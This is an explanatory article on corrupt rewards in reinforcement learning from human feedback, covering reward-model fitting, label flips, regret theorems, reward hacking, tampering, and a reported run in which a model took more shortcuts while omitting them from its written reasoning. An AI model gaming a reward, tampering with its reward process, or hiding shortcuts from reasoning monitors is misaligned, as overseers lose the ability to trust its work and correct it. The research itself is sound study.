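# Corrupt reward models and learning from incorrect human feedback

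## How a reward is learned from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, today mostly language models, to produce output that people judge to be good. Most people can say which of two essays or pieces of advice they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula that scores them. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward and trains the system to maximize it. The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when researchers applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI made it famous with ChatGPT.

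The reward is the weak point of this method because raters can be careless, biased or unable to see what is wrong with an answer, and the model fitted to their choices can add its own errors. A system trained on that reward learns to produce whatever answers score highly, whether or not they are good. Researchers call a reward corrupt when it differs systematically from the designers' standard in some situations, beyond random error.

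The true reward, r, is how good an outcome is by the standard the designers intend, whether or not anyone can measure it. The observed reward, r̂ (read "r-hat"), is the number the training process receives.

### Collecting the comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first take a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

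InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, established the usual method. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields one preference label, a record of which response the rater preferred. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

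The contractors in that project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Still, two screened and instructed people chose differently on more than a quarter of comparisons, and it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether those were close calls, mistakes or real differences of taste. The contractors' instructions for labelling training data also put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request was potentially harmful, while those for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. Even a contractor who made no mistakes therefore labelled the training data by a standard somewhat different from the intended one.

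Since then, developers have passed much of the labelling to other language models. Lambert reports that most popular open datasets for one family of preference-training methods now consist of these synthetic judgements. The mathematics is the same, but the errors now come from the labelling model. GPT-4, for example, tends to favour longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

### Turning comparisons into scores

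To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response a score, and the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, a rater is equally likely to choose either. The probability of choosing the better response is about 0.88 at a reward gap of 2 and about 0.98 at a gap of 4. Some inconsistency is therefore part of the model. At a gap of 2, a rater who follows the formula exactly still picks the worse response about one time in eight.

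The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, this means minimising the loss

−log σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)),

averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred response 2 points ahead. The loss on that pair is then 0.13. If the label had gone the other way, the loss would be 2.13, and training would push the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other, unless other comparisons pushed back. A mistaken label enters the calculation exactly as a correct one does.

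Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same trained policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Developers can therefore set the absolute level of r̂ as they like. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

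The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that all responses to a prompt can be placed on a single scale, as if every rater shared the same tastes, which Lambert treats as a useful approximation. The second is that raters respond to the true reward r. If they respond to something else, such as confidence or length, the fitted r̂ will track that instead, and more comparisons of the same kind will make it track that more closely.

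Testing a reward model against more human labels does not reveal a prejudice that all the raters share, because the test measures only agreement with their labels. In a cross-validation test, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. This is roughly the rate at which the raters agreed with one another.

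### Training the policy

The system being trained is called the policy, written π, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In the final stage, the policy starts as the fine-tuned model, π₀. It generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This cycle repeats many times. In the InstructGPT project, this stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model, r̂, was the only stand-in for human judgement.

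The reward model, however, has learned from responses that earlier versions of the policy produced. As the policy changes, it can move into kinds of text on which nobody ever compared anything. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and train the policy to maximise

average r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one draws responses from the new policy and averages log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty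 keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and prevents a collapse into a few high-scoring answers. A policy that moves too far risks overoptimisation, in which r̂ keeps rising while r falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

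π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the solution takes the starting policy and multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward.

The proof starts by taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging to get r̂ = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Training only approximates this result, because no algorithm can sum over every possible text to find Z, but the formula shows the direction and strength of optimisation's effect on the policy.

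Training can make a rare response common when β is small. Suppose an odd response is a million times less probable than an ordinary one under π₀, but r̂ scores it 2 points higher. With β = 1, training raises the odds of the odd response relative to the ordinary one by a factor of e², about 7, so it remains rare. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the odd response becomes about 485 times more probable than the ordinary one. This is what the designers wanted if the 2 points reflect real quality, but if they reflect a mistake about an unusual kind of text, training has turned a rare mistake into normal behaviour.

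### Other ways of using the judgements

There is a simpler way to exploit a reward model, which involves no further training. In best-of-N, one draws N responses from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest r̂. The model itself does not change, but the responses that survive follow a new distribution, and one can ask how far that has moved from the old one. The standard answer is

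log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with N, reaching only about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000.

Many papers used this expression as the exact KL divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-N can at most select the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to the true value when the N draws are unlikely to contain repeats, which is a fair assumption for long free-form text but not for yes-or-no answers. The paper also showed that, judged by the reward used for selection, best-of-N beats a single draw from the starting policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or about 94%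 for N = 16.

Best-of-N also reweights the starting policy, but by rank. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) expresses the weight in terms of a response's reward quantile q, the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than it does. When repeats are rare, the response's probability is multiplied by about N × q^(N − 1). With N = 16, a response at the top becomes about 16 times more probable, and one at the median about 2,000 times less probable. No response's probability can grow by more than a factor of N, however much the reward model overrates it. The exponential solution has no such limit, because its weights depend on the size of the error as well as the resulting rank.

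Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces r̂ in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). The unknown Z(x) cancels because the loss depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses. The policy therefore encodes a learned reward, and a wrong label affects the policy directly.

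For tasks with checkable answers, developers often take r̂ from an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests for code or a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Some training recipes, such as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, combine these checks with reward models trained on preferences. Automatic checks avoid rater errors, but r̂ can still differ from r. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward for the right final answer is the same whether the model reasoned soundly or guessed and invented the working.

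### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | True reward |
| r̂ | Observed reward, usually the score of a learned reward model |
| π, π₀ | The policy in training and the starting policy |
| β | Weight of the KL penalty; a larger β means a more cautious policy |
| ε | Flip rate: the probability that chance reverses a preference label, whatever the responses contain |

The flip rate adds to the inconsistency already present in the Bradley–Terry model. If a rater would prefer a to b with probability 0.88 and one label in ten is then reversed at random, the recorded label will favour a with probability 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.80.

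Papers use different symbols, and β causes the most confusion. Shapira and colleagues use it for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. Their exp(βr) corresponds to exp(r̂/β) here. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, β measures the noise in raters' choices and divides the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, while a fixed limit on the KL divergence replaces the penalty. Formulas from both papers need converting before they can be compared with those here.

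Some errors in r̂ do no harm. A score that is too high by the same amount for every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and an error about text that the policy never produces may never have an effect. The questions are therefore when errors in r̂ matter, and whether better handling of wrong labels can prevent those errors, given that a label can be wrong by accident, wrong in the same way every time, or a faithful record of a standard that was not quite the intended one.

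## What makes a reward corrupt

A reward can be wrong because a rater misjudges an answer, a sensor fails, or a designer chooses a scoring rule that doesn't match the purpose of the task. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) treated all of these as one problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They proved that no agent can reliably learn to do what its designers intend without some assumption about how the reward goes wrong, and that an agent that allows for errors can fail as badly as one that ignores them. Their agents move around small artificial worlds instead of writing text, but most of the vocabulary also applies to language models.

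### True reward, observed reward and regret

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state also has a reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. For a household robot, a state might be "in the kitchen with dirty dishes", and the actions might be washing up and leaving the room. For a language model, the simplest version treats the prompt as the starting state and the whole response as a single action, which leads to a state made up of the prompt and the response.

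A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function, C. If a state s has true reward r(s), a number between 0 and 1, the agent observes

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s)).

The subscript in C_s means the distortion can differ from state to state, and in many states C_s may change nothing. The agent learns r̂(s) by visiting s, but it never sees r(s) or C. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler version with two reward functions, one true and one observed, and calls a state corrupt if the two differ there.

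Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the total true reward that the best possible policy would have collected over t steps, minus the total true reward that the agent's policy collects. The best possible policy is chosen with knowledge of which world the agent is in. The calculation doesn't use observed reward, so an agent can have the highest possible observed reward and the highest possible regret at the same time.

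### The boat race and the robot in the shower

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. They had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

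Here the true reward might be the boat's finishing position or its time, depending on what the designers intended, and the observed reward is the score. The two agree well enough on most routes, because a boat that follows the course hits targets on the way. A boat that circles in the lagoon loses every race and gets zero true reward, but it scores about 120 points for every 100 earned in an ordinary race.

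Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the reward for each step equals the change in a score assigned to the agent's position. Moving forward and then back therefore gives a total reward of zero, as does any closed loop. The targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, because the agent could collect their rewards again on every lap.

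In the other example, which Everitt and colleagues invented, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In the formalism, C_shower turns every true reward into 1, while C leaves the reward unchanged in every other room. Suppose the true reward is 0.8 for cleaning the kitchen and 0 for standing in the shower. A robot that maximises observed reward will stay in the shower, and its regret will grow by 0.8 at every step.

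Rewards can be corrupt for different reasons. The points counter in CoastRunners worked as its makers built it, and the mistake was using points to measure racing. The robot's designers may have chosen a perfect measure of cleanliness, but a wet sensor gave incorrect readings. Both cases fit the same definition because C describes only the mismatch, not its cause.

### Noise and corruption

Most reinforcement-learning methods can cope with a noisy reward because its errors tend to cancel out. A noisy sensor might read 0.7 or 0.9 when the true reward is 0.8, but if the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has a typical error one tenth as large as that of a single reading. The shower sensor reads 1 every time, so averaging a thousand readings still gives 1 and only makes the robot more certain of the wrong number. Unlike a noisy reward, a corrupt reward can be a biased estimate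 of the true reward.

The size of the error does not determine whether a reward is corrupt, since a noisy reading can be far off and a corrupt one only slightly off. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that r̂ always lies within some small distance of r. They rejected this assumption because all of their examples violate it. A corrupt state can have a very high observed reward and a true reward of zero.

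The same distinction applies to preference labels. A rater's occasional misclicks flip labels at random and behave much like noise, but if raters share a preference for confident answers, that bias does not average out.

### Why no agent can solve the general problem

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for an agent that knows nothing about the corruption, so that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Whatever policy the agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

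The proof is short. Take any world with true reward r and corruption function C, and build its mirror image by reversing both:

r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s), and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

Every good state is now bad and every bad state good. But the observed reward in the mirror world is

C⁻_s(r⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = C_s(r(s)) = r̂(s),

exactly as before. The agent receives the same data in both worlds and therefore behaves in the same way in both.

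At every step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If the agent collects a total of G in the original world over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original world, and m the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is

- M − G in the original world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

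These add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

A robot choosing between two rooms illustrates the factor of one half. In one world, the kitchen is worth 1 per step and the shower 0, and in the other, these values are swapped. If the robot spends k of its 100 steps in the shower, its regret is k in the first world and 100 − k in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 50. Tossing a coin at each step gives an expected regret of exactly 50 in both worlds, so no amount of learning or planning improves on guessing in this example. The worst policy has a worst-case regret of 100, and no policy can reduce that by more than half.

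Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem does not predict well how real systems will perform, because their designers usually know something about how their rewards fail. It is more useful for evaluating proposed remedies. Any method claimed to recover the true reward must rely on an assumption about the errors or on information from outside the reward signal, and one can ask whether that assumption holds.

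Mancuso and colleagues, for example, assume that the true reward changes smoothly between neighbouring states, by no more than a known amount, and that corrupt states break this rule more than any others do. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and marks the worst as corrupt, one after another, until no violations remain. They tested it on a five-by-five grid where the true reward rises towards a goal in one corner, but two other corners report a reward of 11 instead of 6. An ordinary agent went to a false corner and collected an average true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm, the agent collected 64, as much as an agent that saw the true reward, though it needed about 1.8 times as many training episodes. The assumption suits broken sensors better than human biases. If a reward model favours long answers, its error rises gradually with length, so no answer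 stands out as corrupt.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the theorem's two worlds into a game for language models. One of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports in every later round. An independent record of what one round really paid is enough to settle the question. When given this record, Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, identified a lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest one a liar in 38% of the cases in which nothing had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the result may not carry over to models that can work through the evidence first.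 It does show that a system can have the right information and fail to use it correctly.

### Why knowing about the corruption is not enough

A natural response is to build an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues compare two idealised agents. A reward-maximising agent maximises expected observed reward. A corruption-aware agent assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises expected true reward. If it concludes that the shower probably gives false readings, it avoids it.

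The researchers made the task easier than it would usually be. Designers may guarantee that some states are safe from corruption, and among the remaining "risky" states only a limited number are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there as long as it likes. High true rewards are also common, with at least half of the risky states worth 1/2 or more. Even so, there are sets of possible worlds satisfying all these conditions in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step that approaches

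1 − 1/|risky states|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of such states. True reward never exceeds 1, so with many risky states this is close to the worst possible result.

Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting all of them, the corruption-aware agent settles on the state with the highest expected true reward, which we assume is the one with an observed reward of 1. If that state's true reward is 0.1, the state observed at 0.1 has a true reward of 1, and the other eight are correct, the observations are identical and the agent makes the same choice. It then collects 0.1 per step when it could have had 1, a regret of 0.9. With a hundred states and observed rewards from 0.01 to 1, two corrupt states are enough to raise the worst-case regret to at least 0.99, even though corruption affects 2% of the states instead of 20%.

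The corruption-aware agent had considered this world possible but less likely than the other. More observations can't correct that, because the two worlds produce identical observations. Different starting assumptions would only make the agent fail in a different world. An agent that distrusts very high readings will avoid the shower, but it will also avoid a state whose very high reading is correct. The proof works for any starting probabilities that leave the agent with a single favourite state after exploring.

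One objection is that this is a worst case, since if two states in a hundred were corrupt and chosen at random, the agent's favourite would be corrupt only 2% of the time. Everitt and colleagues reply that the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. This reply is convincing for the reward-maximising agent. Because it looks for the highest observed reward, a single inflated reward may be enough to draw it to a corrupt state. The case against the corruption-aware agent is weaker, because its failure depends on how far its starting assumptions are from the truth, and good assumptions could make failure rare.

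An experiment in the same paper supports this for the reward-maximising agent. The researchers placed one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, on a grid with one, two or four goal tiles that had a true reward of 0.9. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward, 100 times for a million steps each. Its average observed reward was about 0.92, but its average true reward never exceeded 0.04. Adding more goal tiles barely helped, because the corrupt tile still had a slightly higher observed reward than any of them. The paper's remedies are quantilisation, which picks at random among many high-reward options, and decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

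### Labels, reward models and channels

In a system trained on human feedback, r̂ is produced in several steps, and any of them can introduce error. The labels may be wrong, the reward model may learn the wrong reward from correct labels, or the machinery that computes and delivers the reward may fail even when the labels and reward model are fine. These errors can have similar symptoms, but they need different remedies, since relabelling data won't fix a broken sensor.

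*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies a case where only the labels are wrong. The researchers trained language models on problems with known answers, using an automatic checker to compare each model's answer with the answer key. For some problems, they sampled 96 responses from the model and replaced the correct answer in the key with the most common wrong one. There was no learned reward model and the checker still worked perfectly, but it now rewarded a mistake the model already tended to make. The results depended heavily on the model family. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers in the key were wrong. Llama models often reached high reward in training but did less well on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers.

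Human labels can be wrong in a similar way when an answer misleads the rater. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), training on human feedback can make models more persuasive, so that evaluators accept incorrect answers more often. A reward model that predicted those evaluators' judgments perfectly would make the same mistakes.

A reward model can be wrong even when every label in its dataset is correct. Suppose the better answer in each pair also happens to be the longer one. A reward model that only counts words would reproduce every label, but it would also give a very high score to a long, wrong answer. The error would appear only when the policy started to produce such answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model's single score hides how uncertain the underlying preferences are, and that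 policies can exploit regions where the model is overconfident and wrong. In its earlier report on the boat race, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but also warned that a neural network extrapolating rewards to new situations could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

The robot in the shower has an error only in its reward channel. In the boat race, the error came earlier, when the researchers used points to measure racing performance. The race involved no labels, learned reward model or broken machinery.

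The choice of what to reward can also cause problems in language models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts, meaning ways to earn reward without doing the task, became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout.

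This was a small run and not part of any production model, but the comparison indicates that the model likely left shortcuts out of its reasoning because the reward penalized mentioning them. A model can raise such a reward by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them, and only the first is an improvement.

### Corruption, hacking and tampering

An observed reward is corrupt when it differs from the true reward, whether or not a policy exploits the difference. The reward in the CoastRunners lagoon was corrupt before any agent found the lagoon. A policy hacks a reward when it exploits an error in the reward to score highly without doing the intended task, and tampers with a reward when it causes the error itself.

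Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the last distinction precise by defining tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes merely gaming a badly chosen reward function. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for example by changing the program that computes it or the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, which carry information about the world. As a partly real example, they cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score, whereas the boat only collected points that the game offered to every player.

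In the paper's terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Tampering often meets both conditions, so it does not require malice or any special interest in the reward mechanism. In 2019 the researchers thought that most agents could not seriously tamper. They mention one possible exception, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". By 2024 researchers had shown that language models can edit files that define a reward function, although, as *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out, those files were not used in training.

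Some cases are hard to classify. The robot short-circuits the sensor by moving into the shower, which one could call tampering, although the 2017 formalism treats the short circuit as a feature of the shower. Persuasive language models raise the same difficulty. If a model's wrong answers convince a rater and the reward model never changes, the rater's mistake does not alter the reward. But if developers train the next reward model on that rater's labels, the policy has helped cause an error that its successor can exploit.

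*Alignment Tampering* describes a related problem, which it calls alignment tampering. A policy uses the feedback process to reinforce particular unwanted behaviours, such as promoting a brand or spreading political propaganda, rather than to obtain more reward. This can happen without poisoned data and without the model being aware that it is in training.

Usage in the wider literature is looser. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues group reward hacking and reward corruption together as problems in which an agent gets unintended reward for any reason, and many papers on language models call nearly every failure of the reward "hacking". The narrower meanings help in choosing a defence, because correcting the reward stops a policy from hacking that particular error, but a policy that can corrupt the reward could do so again.

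### Where the formalism fits reward models badly

Mancuso and colleagues list learning from human preferences among the methods that the corrupt reward framework can describe. The match is imperfect, mainly because the framework treats corruption as a fixed property of each state. The shower, for example, gives the same false reading every time. A reward model changes whenever developers retrain it, and in iterative versions of RLHF they do so repeatedly, using fresh judgements of the latest policy's responses. The same answer can therefore be corrupt under one version and not under another. A flattering answer might score too high under one version and correctly under the next, while the new version scores plain politeness too low.

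In 2017, Everitt and colleagues listed as an open question what happens when the corruption function changes over time and the agent's actions can influence it. The 2019 work on tampering addresses this by giving the implemented reward function parameters that can change from one step to the next, and the intended function a separate set of parameters. One could instead keep the 2017 framework and make the version of the reward model part of the state. But many of the 2017 results require an agent that can visit every state, and no policy can visit the states of a reward model that does not exist yet.

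Even a reward model that never changes has too many states for those results to apply. The number of possible texts is practically unlimited, so a reward model has to generalise from the few it has seen, which spreads its errors to similar texts. This makes counting corrupt states less useful. A slight preference for length changes the reward of nearly every response by a small amount, whereas the 2017 assumption allows errors of any size in a few states and none in the others.

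The definition also needs adjusting for reward models. Under it, every answer to a prompt would be corrupt if all their scores were too high by the same amount, even though that error is harmless. Only errors in the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, and those differences come from the labels.

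## How wrong labels become a wrong reward model

A reward model learns the differences between answers' scores from preference labels, and how wrong labels distort those differences depends on the kind of mistake. A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button brings the scores closer together, while a group of raters who all like long answers can cause the model to score the worse answer higher.

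### Four kinds of label error

The simplest kind is a random flip, such as a misclick, which has the same probability ε for every pair of responses.

Other errors are concentrated in close calls, where the rater has little basis for choosing. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. In some pairs both answers gave harmful advice, such as a workable way to cheat in an exam, and in others both were wrong or irrelevant. The original raters could not mark both as bad, so they had to choose arbitrarily or on some trivial detail.

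Systematic errors consistently favour or penalise the same kind of response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common ones, a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent answers that are wrong. Someone may also poison the data by deliberately submitting false labels to make the trained system behave as they want.

The same cause can produce random or systematic errors. A tired rater may click at random, or may start picking whichever answer is longer.

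### What random flips do to the scores

Let p be the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b. The recorded label favours a if the rater prefers a and no flip occurs, or if the rater prefers b and a flip occurs. The observed preference rate is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Suppose one response is preferred to another with probability p, and each label is flipped with probability ε, regardless of which response it favours. The observed preference rate then differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flips shrink every preference rate's distance from one half by the same factor. While ε is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the order reverses.

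The reward gap shrinks too, but not by a constant factor. With ε = 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these results:

| True reward gap | True preference rate | Observed rate | Gap implied by observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 4.39 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.34 |

The smallest gap shrinks by about 40% and the largest by about 70%. The implied gap cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, however much better one response is.

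Because of this uneven shrinkage, the flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose a is 2.20 points better than b, and b is 2.20 points better than c, so a is about 4.39 points better than c. The flipped labels imply gaps of 1.05 between a and b, 1.05 between b and c, and 1.34 between a and c. On a single scale, the last gap should be the sum of the first two, about 2.09. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put a about 0.82 points above b, and b about 0.82 points above c.

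The order survives in this example, but it can fail for responses that raters don't compare directly. Suppose raters compare a only with c, and they also compare another response, d, with a response m, and m with c. If d beats m by 2 points and m beats c by 2 points, d is 4 points better than c and should rank below a. But with the flipped labels, d scores about 1.97 points above c and a only 1.34, so d ranks above a. Comparing every response to a prompt with every other, as the InstructGPT project did, avoids this problem.

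Flips also make each label less informative. If each label is flipped with probability ε, it takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to tell which of two nearly equal responses raters prefer. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

With enough labels, random flips mostly shrink the gaps between the rewards that the model assigns. The exponential solution for the policy depends on r̂ only through r̂/β, so halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling β. The policy moves less, but still in roughly the right direction, and developers who know ε can correct the training loss for the flips.

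All of this relies on knowing that the flip rate ε is below one half. Labels with a flip rate of 0.8 look exactly like labels with a flip rate of 0.2 from raters with the opposite preferences. This is the mirror-image problem from the no-free-lunch theorem. The assumption is easy to accept here because few people expect raters to be wrong most of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2.

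### Training reward models on flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used real text to test the effect of wrong labels, flipping 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two reward models on each version, DeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion, each from several random starting points. The test set was 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

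The reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, fell steadily as the flip rate rose. According to the curves Wu fitted, it halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs the model ranks in the same order as the label, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, DeBERTa's accuracy dropped to chance.

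Wu finds this worrying because accuracy is the standard check on a reward model. The flip formula makes it less surprising, since accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips mostly shrink the gap between the scores without changing their order. Consistent with this, confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test pairs to almost none at a flip rate of 50%, while confident wrong ones did not become more common.

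The formula does not fully explain Gemma's 32.6%. If the models fitted the labels perfectly, every gap would have at least halved by a flip rate of 25%, so the 32.6% must partly reflect the network, its training or the fitted curve.

Accuracy also doesn't capture some changes in the model's rankings. At a flip rate of 10%, the corrupted model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6.1% of pairs moved out of agreement with their labels and about 5.2% moved into agreement. Two clean models with different starting points would probably also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels may not account for all of the 11.3%.

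Flipping labels also made the scores depend more on length. The Pearson correlation between length and score was 0.16 in the model trained on clean labels and 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, reached 0.39. Wu's main comparison, from 0.16 to 0.39, exaggerates the trend because it mixes the two measures. Labels flipped at a rate of 50% contain no information about length or anything else, so the tendency to rank by length must come from the network, its training or chance.

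Wu ran a best-of-N test to see whether corrupted scores lead to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model chose the answer it scored highest from N candidates, with N up to 64. The clean reward model served as the gold reward model and scored the chosen answers. With clean labels, selection raised the gold score by 0.335. At a flip rate of 50%, selection did no better than picking an answer at random, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew.

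The model's own scores rise because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of eight, even if the numbers are random. Developers who track progress by r̂ alone could still mistake this rise for improvement. The gold score stayed flat here, whereas it falls in overoptimisation.

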